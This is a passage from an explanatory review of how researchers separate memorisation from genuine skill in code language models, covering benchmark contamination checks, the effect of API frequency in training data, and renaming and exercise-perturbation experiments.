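The index contained 56% of SmolLM's exact continuations, 44% of StarCoder2's and 26% of Mellum's, so the share fell as model size increased. Mellum's undisclosed training data may explain some of this decline. But the decline would also be expected if larger models are better at inferring the next few tokens, and so produce more exact continuations that they never memorised.

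The test had no control group. All the passages came from methods with boilerplate, so nobody knows how often the same models would continue other Java code exactly. Patterns fill only a fifth of a typical method, so many passages probably fell partly or wholly outside them. The rates are therefore poor evidence that boilerplate is especially easy to memorise. The next-line results include a comparison, which makes them better evidence that boilerplate is easy to predict.

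### New repositories with old code in them

A date cut-off can apply to files or to repositories. Dating files by their last change is the weaker rule, because most edits leave most of a file unchanged. Chopra looked at the files that a commit (one recorded set of changes) adds or modifies. New text made up 8.7% of those files in the median repository and 1.9% in a group of large, long-running projects. If a date window such as SAFIM's uses the date of the last change, the files it admits can consist largely of older code.

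The updated version of RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, uses the stricter rule. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested CodeLlama-34B, DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and GPT-4o on 5,054 RepoBench questions from 580 repositories created between 6 October and 31 December 2023. They describe these dates as having minimal overlap with the models' reported cut-offs. In each question, the model must write the first line in a file to use something defined in another file.

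BenchChecker looks for signs that a model has trained on a repository's code, using only the model's output. It picks words that occur repeatedly in the repository, occur in few others, and are hard to guess from the code before them. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, estimates this difficulty. The tested model then receives the code before each word and generates many continuations. BenchChecker counts a hit if any of them gives the exact word.

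Some hits will occur even on unfamiliar code. Let $P_0$ be the hit rate for a repository that the model has not seen. If the model scores $k$ hits in $n$ independent attempts, the probability of doing at least that well without having seen the repository is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For example, with $P_0 = 0.08$, about the best setting Wu and colleagues found for Python, a model would score four hits in 50 attempts on average. Eight hits would give $p \approx 0.04$. They treat any $p$ below 0.05 as strong evidence that the repository's code was in the training data. In practice, they also give more weight to rarer, less guessable words.

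BenchChecker flagged 78 of the 580 repositories (13.4%) for CodeLlama, 82 (14.1%) for DeepSeekCoder and 68 (11.7%) for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues round these shares up to "approximately 15%". If the test is well calibrated, a threshold of 0.05 would flag up to 5% of unseen repositories by chance, or at most 29 of the 580. That leaves at least 39 to 53 flags per model, or 7% to 9% of the repositories, not explained by chance. Between 278 and 292 repositories had $p = 1$, the value the formula gives when there are no hits, so the number of chance flags may be well below 29. It could also be higher, because words from the same repository are not fully independent and $P_0$ is only an estimate.

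A repository's creation date is a poor guide to the age of its contents. The test flagged `xuechengzaixian`, a collection of Java teaching projects, for all three models, and a project with the same name and similar content has been on GitHub since 2018. In a separate check on repositories newer than the test models' training data, Wu and colleagues attributed 90.3% of the wrong flags to reused code.

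Exact-match scores were up to 60% higher on questions from flagged repositories than on the rest. Memorisation may explain the gap, but repositories assembled from tutorials and templates may also be easier for any competent model, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

BenchChecker is designed to ignore common code, so its flags indicate reuse of particular older projects rather than familiar library calls. An unflagged repository may still be full of calls to `BufferedReader`. With StarCoder, the test raised no false alarms on repositories created after the model's training data ended. Without the requirement that words be rare, the false-alarm rate rose to 48.6%, because StarCoder supplied common words so often that it appeared to have trained on many of these new repositories.

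### Low leakage rates, familiar calls

Researchers who search training data for benchmark items usually find few of them. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with StarCoder's training data. They searched for near copies using Jaccard similarity over two-token fragments, with a threshold of 0.7, and had experienced programmers check every returned pair. Only 28% of the pairs were real duplicates. On average, 4.8% of the items in Python benchmarks had a duplicate in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

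Even the Python average is raised considerably by one benchmark, QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms with a bug in each. All of it had leaked because the training data contained a copy of its repository. Without it, the average leakage for the other 35 Python benchmarks is about 2%. The benchmarks that depend most on libraries were among those with the least leakage. Zhou and colleagues found no leaked items in DS-1000, which tests data-science libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, or in BigCodeBench, whose tasks call functions from many libraries. They found 0.1% leakage in two benchmarks for repairing misused Java API calls.

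These low rates are compatible with Minkov's results because the two studies measure different things. A model may have seen every call in a test item without the item having leaked. For example, an item's ten library calls might each occur in thousands of training files, with no file combining them in the same way. A model may also have trained on an item whose code resembles nothing else in its data. One copied repository was enough to bring QuixBugs's leakage rate to 100%, which shows how little the rate depends on libraries.

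The search also misses some leaked items. If a training file with $N$ distinct fragments contains a whole test item with $n$, their similarity is $n/N$, which reaches 0.7 only if the file has at most about 1.4 times as many fragments as the item. The search would usually miss a twenty-line function copied into a file of several hundred lines. The published rates are therefore better read as minimums, especially for benchmarks made of short functions.

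Leaked problems can still make a large difference to results. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. But Zhou and colleagues found only 108 leaked problems in the set, so 4.4% amounts to fewer than five solved. Many of the copies came from collections of solutions to LeetCode, a site for practising coding problems, and problems with many posted solutions may be easier anyway.

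Leakage is also hard to detect from a model's behaviour, because a model can find an item predictable either from having seen that item or from having seen a lot of similar code. Zhou and colleagues tried to detect leakage using perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable, on a test set with equal numbers of leaked and clean items. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Keep Evaluation Fair* that this classified only 40% to 50% of items correctly, no better than chance, and argue that perplexity mainly reflects familiarity with common patterns.

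## How scores rise with the frequency of an API in training data

If code models answer from memory, they should do better on APIs that occur often in their training data. Testing this requires counting how often each API occurs in the training data or in a public stand-in for it. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) did this for CloudAPIBench, a benchmark they introduced in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. The models they tested are now old, but more recent studies tend to compare whole libraries, which differ in much more than frequency.

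### Sorting cloud APIs by frequency

CloudAPIBench has 622 Python tasks that use the cloud services of Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure). Each prompt imports the provider's library and creates a client, the object that sends requests to one service. A comment then describes what the next line should do, and the prompt ends at `response = client.` for the model to complete the call. For example, the correct function for the comment "Add a user to an IAM group" is `add_user_to_group` (IAM manages AWS users and their permissions). Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the comments from the official documentation, and Jain and colleagues fixed the problems they noticed.

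An API's frequency here is the number of calls to, and definitions of, functions with its name in the files of The Stack v2 connected with AWS or Azure. Low-frequency APIs have 0 to 10 occurrences, medium-frequency APIs 11 to 100, and high-frequency APIs more than 100. The published percentages imply that these bands contain 267, 150 and 205 tasks.

Jain and colleagues score models by valid invocation. A program tries to bind the model's call to a stub, which is an empty function with the API's real signature. The call fails if it omits a required argument or includes an argument that does not exist, but a call with a made-up group name can still pass. The table shows the percentage of valid calls for five of the twelve models, with HumanEval scores for comparison.

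| Model | Low (0 to 10) | Medium (11 to 100) | High (over 100) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.58% | 78.67% | 93.66% | 90.20% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 34.83% | 70.00% | 90.24% | 52.45% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 5.24% | 22.67% | 79.02% | 32.13% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 24.72% | 57.33% | 88.78% | 44.15% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 11.61% | 37.33% | 84.39% | 31.44% |

For all twelve models, scores fall steeply as APIs become rarer. GPT-4o's score drops 55 points from the high-frequency band to the low-frequency band, far more than the low band's margin of error of about six points either way.

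Strong and weak models also score closest together in the high band. GPT-4o scored twice as high as StarCoder2-15B on HumanEval but beat it by only five points on high-frequency APIs. The largest DeepSeekCoder model beat the smallest by 11 points in the high band, 47 in the medium band and 30 in the low band. Perhaps small models need to see a call more often before they learn it, which would fit earlier findings that larger models memorise more. But larger models may also be better at guessing calls they have never seen.

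Of GPT-4o's errors on low-frequency APIs, 53% were calls to functions that do not exist, 34% were calls to the right function with the wrong arguments, and 13% were calls to a real function that did something else.

### What new prompts rule out

Jain and colleagues wrote new prompts to keep test items out of the models' training data, so a model cannot pass by continuing a memorised copy of the test file. It can still get a call right in the other three ways.

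Most importantly, a model can still recall a function's signature. If `add_user_to_group` appeared in hundreds of programs in its training data, the model may have memorised that the function takes a `GroupName` and a `UserName`, which is all it needs to pass. The prompts also begin with lines that AWS programmers write all the time, such as `import boto3` and `client = boto3.client("iam")`, and a model may have learned which calls usually follow them.

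The effect of API frequency is even harder to isolate in tasks taken from real code. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) tested open models on requests to web services. The models averaged 13% correct on newly written tasks in which they had to write the whole request, and 47% on tasks from real repositories. The study suggests that the real tasks use common API patterns that the models had seen in training. That is plausible, but the models may also have seen the files themselves, and real files can contain more clues about the right answer. CloudAPIBench is better evidence on frequency because its prompts have the same form in every frequency band.

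### Other libraries and newer models

The gap between common and uncommon APIs also appears outside cloud computing. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) compared Pandas, which matched 5.4 million code files on GitHub, with four less common libraries. Without documentation, models solved 56.29% of the Pandas tasks on average, and 18.48% to 41.39% of the tasks for the other libraries. Each library had different tasks, so some of this gap may come from harder tasks.

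*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* found that the web services that were especially easy or hard differed from model to model, and attributed this to how common the services were in each model's training data. But if frequency in public code were the main cause, the same services should be easy for every model, unless the models' training data differed a lot. Most models did do best on the same service, Google Calendar.

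*Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (Matsuda, Machida and Lo, 2026) describes a long tail in the use of individual Java methods, where a few methods such as `List.add` account for much of all use and most are rare. Training minimises the average error over all examples, which favours the common methods.

In one test, three older models had to predict a sequence of API methods from a description and the first lines of a function. Among items with the most common 10% of methods, all three models were right on 75% of those that at least one got right, compared with 68% among the remaining items. Common methods are therefore somewhat more likely to be easy for every model, but these percentages do not show how accurate the models were in each group.

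The best available comparison for current models is between PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy in the data from Cipollone and colleagues, and the scores do not follow the expected order. The table shows how often each library appeared in the collected code, and how often GPT-5.5 named the missing function correctly when given a description of it. The scores are for APIs that stayed the same across versions.

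| Library | Uses in the collected code | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1,435,824 | 90.4% |
| NumPy | 302,013 | 88.0% |
| SciPy | 23,761 | 95.4% |

SciPy is by far the least used of the three libraries but has the highest score, and it also scored highest for the other models in the breakdown by library. This may be because many SciPy functions do something specific, so a description easily identifies them. All three libraries may also be common enough that further examples make little difference.

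CloudAPIBench gives some evidence that the gain from higher frequency levels off. Its high band starts at 101 occurrences, and even the weakest model scored 79% there. An API with a few hundred occurrences is obscure compared with PyTorch, so removing only the famous libraries from a benchmark would leave many APIs that models handle well.

### What happens when the model can look up the signature

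Models may score low on rare APIs because they haven't learned the APIs or because the tasks are harder to program. Jain and colleagues tested these explanations by adding documentation for the correct function to StarCoder2-3B's prompt in every task and varying how much of it they included.

| Added to the prompt | Valid calls, all tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.80% |
| Function name | 52.73% |
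| Name and short description | 53.22% |
| Name and list of arguments | 86.82% |
| Name, description and list of arguments | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 88.75% |

Most of the improvement came from the list of arguments, which more than doubled StarCoder2-3B's score. The API's name and this list together average about 53 tokens. With the list, StarCoder2-3B, which has 3 billion weights, did better than GPT-4o did without documentation (66.40%). Most of StarCoder2-3B's failures were therefore due to missing facts about the API, since it could write a valid call once it had them.

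The name alone added only 11 points, so choosing the right function was a smaller problem for this model than getting the arguments right. Argument errors can also appear on common APIs. In one high-frequency task, CodeGemma-7B called the correct function, `complete_lifecycle_action`, with three valid arguments and an invented one, `LifecycleHookToken`.

This experiment is good evidence that knowledge of signatures limits the score. It is weaker evidence about where that knowledge comes from when the model has no documentation, because StarCoder2-3B may remember the arguments of common functions, or those arguments may be easier to guess.

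To test the effect of unreliable documentation search, Jain and colleagues also gave models one piece of documentation per task, which was for the right function only half the time. StarCoder2-3B's score on low-frequency APIs still rose from 11.61% to 46.07%, but its score on high-frequency APIs fell from 84.39% to 67.32%. GPT-4o's high-frequency score fell much further, from 93.66% to 54.63%.

The size of GPT-4o's drop suggests that it usually followed the wrong documentation. If it wrote a valid call 95% of the time with the right documentation, it must have done so only about 14% of the time with the wrong documentation. Yet it had handled nearly all of these tasks without documentation. How much a model answers from memory therefore depends on the prompt as well as on what it has stored.

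### Why accuracy does not reveal the share from memory

The formula from the toy calculation applies to each frequency band separately. Let $a$ be the accuracy in a band, $m$ the share of items that the model answers from memory, and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Here $g$ includes lucky guesses as well as calls that the model works out from the context. Then

$$a = m + (1 - m)\,g$$

A benchmark measures only $a$. For any $m$ from zero up to $a$ (as long as $m$ is below 1), there is a value of $g$ that gives the same score:

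$$g = \frac{a - m}{1 - m}$$

For GPT-4o on high-frequency APIs, $a = 0.9366$. This result is consistent with $g = 0.9366$ if the model answered nothing from memory, and with $g = (0.9366 - 0.9)/0.1 = 0.366$ if it answered 90% of the items from memory.

Adding more test items does not help, because it only makes the estimate of $a$ more precise. The frequency bands help only with further assumptions. Suppose that GPT-4o answers no low-frequency items from memory, so that $g$ is 0.3858, and that $g$ is the same in every band. Then the share answered from memory in the high band would be

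$$m = \frac{0.9366 - 0.3858}{1 - 0.3858} \approx 0.90,$$

and the same calculation gives about 0.65 for the medium band.

These figures are estimates that depend on the assumed value of $g$. If common APIs are easier to guess and $g$ is 0.7 in the high band, $m$ falls to 0.79, and if $g$ is 0.9, $m$ falls to 0.37. But the low band includes APIs with up to ten occurrences, and GPT-4o may have memorised some of them. In that case its true $g$ in the low band is below 0.3858, and $m$ in the high band could be above 0.90. How much of the gradient comes from memory therefore depends largely on whether $g$ also rises with frequency.

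### Other reasons why common APIs might be easier

Models may score higher on popular functions because those functions have simpler signatures. Jain and colleagues partly dealt with this by aiming for an even spread in the number of required arguments within each frequency band, which should keep the high band from filling up with functions that need no arguments. But argument names also affect difficulty. An argument called `name` is easier to guess than one called `LifecycleActionToken`, and nobody has compared argument names across the bands.

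Models are unlikely to guess a complete signature correctly. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) asked three models for the signatures of functions in ndonnx and numba-cuda, two Python libraries chosen because the models were unlikely to know them. Counting only exact matches, the best first-attempt scores were 0.22% on ndonnx and 7.32% on numba-cuda. According to the study, a model could guess some signatures that have a single basic parameter. A valid call is much easier to guess than a complete signature because it can leave out every optional argument, so these results don't give a value for $g$ on CloudAPIBench.

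Function names may matter more. The comment "Add a user to an IAM group" contains nearly every word of `add_user_to_group`, so a programmer who had never used AWS might guess the name. But some rare functions have equally obvious names, such as `send_dtmf_tones` in the low band, which has the comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call". In another low-frequency task, the comment was a request for the latest upgrade details for a "compose deployment". CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist, instead of `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The model had apparently built the name from the comment, which works only when the real name uses the same words.

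The way Jain and colleagues count frequency could make common APIs look more predictable. They count functions by name across all AWS or Azure files, and many services have functions with the same name, such as `list_tags_for_resource` in AWS. Unless their extra checks separate the services, such a function can have a high count even if hardly anyone uses it with a particular service. A model could then get the call right by carrying over the name from other services. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the counts contain some noise.

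Zhuo, Du and colleagues (2023) studied whether code models' knowledge of API names carries over to APIs they had not seen in training, in *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?*. They took API names from code commonly used for training, hid one token at a time, and asked ten models to fill it in. For example, a model might see `numpy.linalg.multi_dot` with the letters `lin` missing. They also separated the APIs into seen and unseen, and found that the models' knowledge of Python API names generalised to the unseen ones.

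So a correct name doesn't prove that a model has seen the API before. But the test is much easier than writing a call, because the rest of the name stays visible and anyone who knows that libraries often abbreviate linear algebra as `linalg` could fill the gap. The ten models were also small and early by current standards.

An example from Zhuo and colleagues suggests that a version of CodeBERT had memorised particular wording. When they wrote `tensorflow.compat.v2.boolean_mask` as a call, the model filled in the hidden token correctly at every level of the name except `v2`. When they rewrote the same name as an import statement, it did worse on some of the tokens. A model that had learned how the library was organised should have done about equally well on both. This is only one example, and the import statement also splits the name differently, which changes the context around each hidden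 token.

Unlike the other explanations, age and documentation could increase memorisation itself. An older API usually has more code that uses it, and also more tutorials, manuals and answered questions. A new API has little of any of these. Jain and colleagues open their paper with an AWS function released in 2023, which StarCoder2-15B got wrong by calling a function that does not exist. An API's count in The Stack v2 may therefore partly reflect how much other text about it was in the model's training data.

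A model can also draw on text that is not about the library. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), which studies APIs that changed after the models' training, one model passed the option `genz-malek` to SciPy's `cubature` function. The study classes this option as invented, but SciPy has one called `genz-malik`, named after a published method of numerical integration. The model may have imperfectly recalled the method from mathematical writing. A count of SciPy code would not include that exposure.

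Jain and colleagues measured confidence by the lowest probability that a model gave to any token in the function's name. They had the models look up documentation whenever this fell below 0.8 or the function did not exist. GPT-4o needed a lookup on 3.41% of high-frequency tasks, 9.33% of medium-frequency tasks and 50.56% of low-frequency tasks. It was clearly more confident about common names, but this does not show that it had memorised them, because the comment can also make a name obvious.

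### Guessing whatever is most common

A model can also score well on common APIs by guessing from base rates, meaning how often programmers use each option overall. Suppose 40% of programs with a certain opening go on to call function A, and the rest call one of many others. A model that always writes A will be right on 40% of items drawn at random from those programs. If the tester sorts the items by how common the correct function is, the model will score 100% on items whose answer is A and 0% on the others.

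This makes scores rise steeply with API frequency even if the model cannot infer what any particular program needs. In the formula, these lucky guesses raise $g$ for common APIs and lower it for rare ones, so the assumption that $g$ is constant would fail. CloudAPIBench limits the effect because the comment describes the required function, but a model that is uncertain between two similar names will still tend to choose the more common one.

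In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) found signs of such habits. They gave eight models 525 tasks from BigCodeBench, after removing any task whose description named a library used in its reference solution. They told the models to use an outside library but let them choose which one, and each model answered every task three times.

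Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries across all the tasks, and the reference solutions use 34, so the number alone does not show that the models chose too narrowly. Twist and colleagues treat it as a lack of diversity because more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

Twist and colleagues' results for NumPy are more convincing. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 (63%) of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. Some of those uses may have been reasonable, since a task can have several good solutions, and the instruction to use an outside library may have encouraged others. However, the team found similar preferences when it changed how strictly the prompt asked for a library.

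The habit would often raise a model's score on a benchmark that checks which library it chooses. The other 220 reference solutions do use NumPy, so a program that always imported it, without reading the task, would include a library from the reference solution 42% of the time. When Twist and colleagues asked for the initial code of a database project, all eight models used SQLAlchemy, a popular database library, in at least 99% of their responses. SQLAlchemy may be a sensible default, but such a consistent choice is little evidence of whether a model can match a library to a project's needs.

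*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) compared models' answers to older Stack Overflow questions with their answers to recent ones that the models were less likely to have seen in training. The imported libraries were about equally popular in both sets. The study treats this as evidence that leaked questions had little effect on its findings, and suggests that models may fall back on popular imports when a question is new to them. If so, a model could keep much of its score on new questions because the popular library is often the right one.

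Benchmark builders can lower the score from such guesses by limiting how often each answer appears. Cipollone and colleagues keep only the first use of each function name in a file, and for APIs that stay the same across versions, they use at most three snippets per API and version. A model that always outputs the most common PyTorch function would therefore get very few items right.

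## Experiments that change the problem or the names to separate recall from skill

Researchers cannot tell from a score alone how many answers a model recalled, so some keep the library fixed and change the test item to make a memorised answer wrong or harder to retrieve. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li et al., 2022) reports a small pilot study that did this with NumPy exercises. The model it tested is long out of date, but among experiments of this kind, its design is still the closest to a test of library calls.

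### The old answer to a changed exercise

The pilot used 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set of 100 short NumPy problems whose solutions GitHub users had copied more than 4,700 times. Codex-002, a code model from OpenAI, answered each exercise ten times and got 72.5% right. Lai and colleagues then changed the exercises in two ways. Some changes only reworded the text or the code around the gap, so the published solution still worked. Others changed the meaning, for example from asking for a maximum to asking for a minimum. Codex-002 scored 50.8% on the reworded exercises and 23.6% on those whose meaning had changed.

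One exercise asks for the coordinates of the 100th element in an array of shape (6, 7, 8). NumPy's `unravel_index` function converts an element's position in a flat list into coordinates. Python counts from zero, so the 100th element is at position 99, and the published solution is `np.unravel_index(99, (6,7,8))`, which gives (1, 5, 3). In the reworded version, someone has an array of this shape and needs the index of the 100th element, so the solution is the same. The version with a changed meaning asks for the 99th element, which is at position 98 and has coordinates (1, 5, 2), so a model that still writes 99 has given the solution to the published exercise instead.

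Codex-002 gave the old answer in 36% of the cases with a changed meaning, more often than it gave the right one. This is better evidence of memory than the drop in accuracy, because extra difficulty would explain more wrong answers but not why so many of them were the solution to the original exercise. The changed exercises may have been harder for the model, even though Lai and colleagues judged them equally hard for people. When the researchers made other problems harder on purpose, Codex-002's score fell by 25.8 points, more than it lost from the rewording in the pilot.

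Some old answers may still have been ordinary mistakes. In the `unravel_index` example, a model that fails to account for Python's zero-based indexing would also write 99. Asking for the 250th element would have been a better change, because no common mistake would turn 250 into 99. Lai and colleagues also had no comparison model trained without numpy-100, which would have shown how often the old answers appear without memorisation.

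Every version of an exercise used NumPy, and many changes also kept the same function. A model that knows how `unravel_index` works has that advantage before and after the change, so the drop points to memory of particular exercises and their solutions rather than knowledge of the library. A popularity filter would treat the two versions alike because they call the same function.

Scores dropped much less on the full DS-1000 benchmark, which Lai and colleagues built from 451 Stack Overflow problems in seven libraries, than on numpy-100. Codex-002 lost 3.4 points after rewording and 9.0 after changes of meaning. Lai and colleagues suggest that the DS-1000 solutions had fewer copies online. The drop after changes of meaning was 3.6 points for Pandas, 7.7 for NumPy and 34.6 for PyTorch, although PyTorch had far fewer popular questions on Stack Overflow than the other two. The PyTorch figure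 is unreliable because it comes from only 11 problems. Still, the results give no sign that the effect grows with a library's popularity.

### What renaming removes

Changing exercises by hand is slow, but a program can do most of the renaming. It replaces the name of each variable, function or class with a new one everywhere it appears. The code behaves as before but looks less like the version in the training data. Testers often take a lower score on the renamed code as a sign of memorisation. This assumes that renaming affects only memory, so that $m$ falls in the earlier formula while $g$ stays the same.

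Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tried this with a task that should not depend on names at all, predicting a program's output. They used 96 solutions to programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 37 items from ClassEval, which consists of Python classes. They renamed each program in four ways:

- placeholders such as `var1`;
- strings of characters that look alike;
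- terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine;
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

The table shows the percentage of correct first answers on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
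| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

All sixteen scores on renamed programs are lower than the score with original names, as are fifteen of the sixteen on ClassEval. Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help a model retrieve memorised code and its output. To test this, they gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model still predicted the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o predicted the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times, and DeepSeek V3 never did.

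As in the NumPy pilot, the old outputs are good evidence of memory, because they answer a different question from the one in the prompt. But lost memory does not seem to explain most of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names left the fewest old outputs, yet they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 points, while look-alike strings lowered it by 14.2. For Llama 4 Maverick, the drops were 4.7 and 23.8 points, respectively. If lost memory were the main cause, misleading names should have lowered accuracy at least as much as look-alike strings. A simpler explanation is that look-alike strings are hard to tell apart. The counts of old outputs are small, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

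Names also carry information for someone who has never seen the code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated programs. The models, most of them now old, often described what the borrowed names suggested rather than what the code did, which memory of the original programs cannot explain. In a separate type-inference test, names mattered less when the surrounding code was enough to give the answer.

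Renaming variables could make the library call in the embedding item harder to complete. Suppose a tester renames `n_words`, `max_len` and `d_model` to `var1`, `var2` and `var3`. The line above the gap becomes `nn.Embedding(var1, var3)`, and the correct answer becomes `nn.Embedding(var2, var3)`. The comment still mentions positions, but the name `var2` doesn't indicate a maximum length, so the renamed version would be harder even for a programmer who had never seen the file.

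### Renaming tasks that a model has and has not seen

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested whether renaming removes only the effect of memory. In their tasks, a model reads a description in English and writes a specification in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can behave over time. Writing a specification is very different from completing a library call, so the results are only indirect evidence. But TLA+ suits the experiment because a tool called TLC can explore every state that a small version of the system can reach. The researchers used TLC to check that each renamed specification still worked, and to grade answers by behaviour.

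They first replaced the names in 111 tasks with random ones, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3% to 18.2%. Most of this drop, which would normally be attributed to memorisation, came from the grading. The usual grader looks for properties by name, and in 78 tasks it required at least one name that the description did not mention. For example, one task required a property called `TypeOK`, which became `Octvcq` after renaming. A model can guess `TypeOK` because it is a common convention in TLA+, but it cannot guess `Octvcq`. On these 78 tasks, Opus 4.8's score fell from 11.3% to zero.

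Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour, which they could do for 90 tasks. On those tasks, the drop for Opus 4.8 shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1 (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 7.3), and the drop for GPT-5 shrank from 2.4 points to zero. The same error could occur in a benchmark of library calls that renames a function, scores by exact match and does not give the model the new name.

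They also gave Opus 4.8 the start of each published specification and asked it to continue the file. In 46 cases, its continuation shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the real one. After renaming, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on those tasks and 11.1 points on the others, so reproducing a file did not predict a larger drop. Opus 4.8 also reached the 50-token threshold on 25 renamed files that exist nowhere online, because TLA+ files share a lot of boilerplate.

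Bisharat and colleagues controlled what the models had trained on, to separate the effect of memory from the effect of new names. They split the tasks at random into two halves and fine-tuned two copies each of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model, the two copies trained on different halves and on the same 292 other tasks, so only one copy had seen each test task. The table shows Gemma's accuracy when graded by behaviour.

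| | Original names | New names | Cost of renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that had seen the task | 22.0% | 17.1% | 4.9 points |
| Copy that had not | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 points |
| Gain from having seen it | 8.0 points | 4.4 points | 3.6 points |

The 3.6 points in the bottom right corner are a difference-in-differences. If $c$ is the accuracy with original names and $r$ the accuracy with new names, then

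$$\mathrm{DiD} = (c_{\text{seen}} - r_{\text{seen}}) - (c_{\text{unseen}} - r_{\text{unseen}}) = 4.9 - 1.3 = 3.6.$$

The second bracket is how much renaming lowers performance when the model has not trained on the task. Subtracting it leaves the part of the drop that depends on having seen the task. Both rows cover the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result.

The estimate of 3.6 points assumes that, without memory, renaming would lower both copies' scores by the same number of points. If it lowered them by the same proportion instead, the copy that had seen the task would lose about 2.0 points for reasons other than memory, and the estimate would fall to 2.9. The 95% interval for the 3.6-point estimate runs from −0.9 to 8.2, so the true value could be zero.

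Renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on unseen tasks (95% interval 2.0 to 8.4). The drop on seen tasks was 3.3 points larger (the difference-in-differences, −0.2 to 7.3), or about 8 points in total. Attributing that whole drop to memory of those tasks would overestimate the effect of memory by a factor of about 2.5.

"Unseen" here means absent from the fine-tuning data. The specifications come from public GitHub repositories, so Qwen may have seen some of them in its original training, and memory could account for part of the 4.9 points. That part is probably small, because open models solved at most 1% of such tasks on the same benchmark in earlier tests. The effect of new names is also uncertain. In a second pair of Qwen copies, fine-tuned on the test specifications without their descriptions, renaming reduced performance on unseen tasks by only 0.4 points (−3.6 to 4.4).

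Some memory survives renaming. Training on a task raised Qwen's average log-probability per token of the reference specification by 0.34 with the original names and by 0.18 with the new ones. About half of the gain remained, perhaps because renaming preserves the specification's structure. A drop in performance after renaming can overstate the effect of memory, because new names make the task harder, or understate it, because some memory remains.

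Meeus and colleagues also controlled for exposure, but they did not rename anything, so their results do not show what new names cost.

### Checking each test item against the training data

In *Model See, Model Do*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used models' existing exposure to code from training. They collected 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, along with their fixes, and checked whether the buggy or fixed version of each was in The Stack v2. They then compared the models' behaviour on pairs with different exposure, which they call exposure-aware evaluation. The models were StarCoder2, which had trained on that corpus, and two others that had trained on it along with other data.

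Searching all 68 terabytes for every item would be slow, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Data Portraits, a tool that keeps a 90-gigabyte record of the corpus. It divides each file into stretches of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stores a fingerprint of each stretch. A query can start anywhere within a stretch, so only a query of at least $50 + 50 - 1 = 99$ characters is guaranteed to contain a complete one. They padded shorter lines with surrounding code.

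The record contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. The study then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two versions. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B rated the fix as more probable under two measures.

| Version in the training data | By average token probability | By lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|
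| Only the fix | 60% | 68% |
| Neither | 54% | 76% |
| Both | 49% | 73% |
| Only the bug | 38% | 78% |

Whether exposure appears to matter depends on the measure. By average probability, the model preferred the fix most often when it had seen only the fix, but by lowest probability, it preferred the fix slightly more often when it had seen only the bug.

When the models wrote the missing line themselves, they reproduced the bug most often if they had seen only the bug. They also wrote more bugs than fixes when the record contained neither version. These bugs may look like normal code, since the original programmers missed them. One type of bug resembles an API completion item. The programmer called a version of a method that takes too few arguments, and the fix calls one that takes more. For this type, having seen only the bug shifted the models' preference from the fix to the bug. The methods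 could belong to the project itself, so even this is indirect evidence about outside libraries.

The groups also differ in more than exposure. Bugs in the bug-only group lasted an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 6,373 in the fix-only group. A bug that survives that long may be harder to notice, and so look more natural to a model that has never seen it. Random assignment, as in the TLA+ experiment, avoids this problem.

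### How much survives when the input loses information

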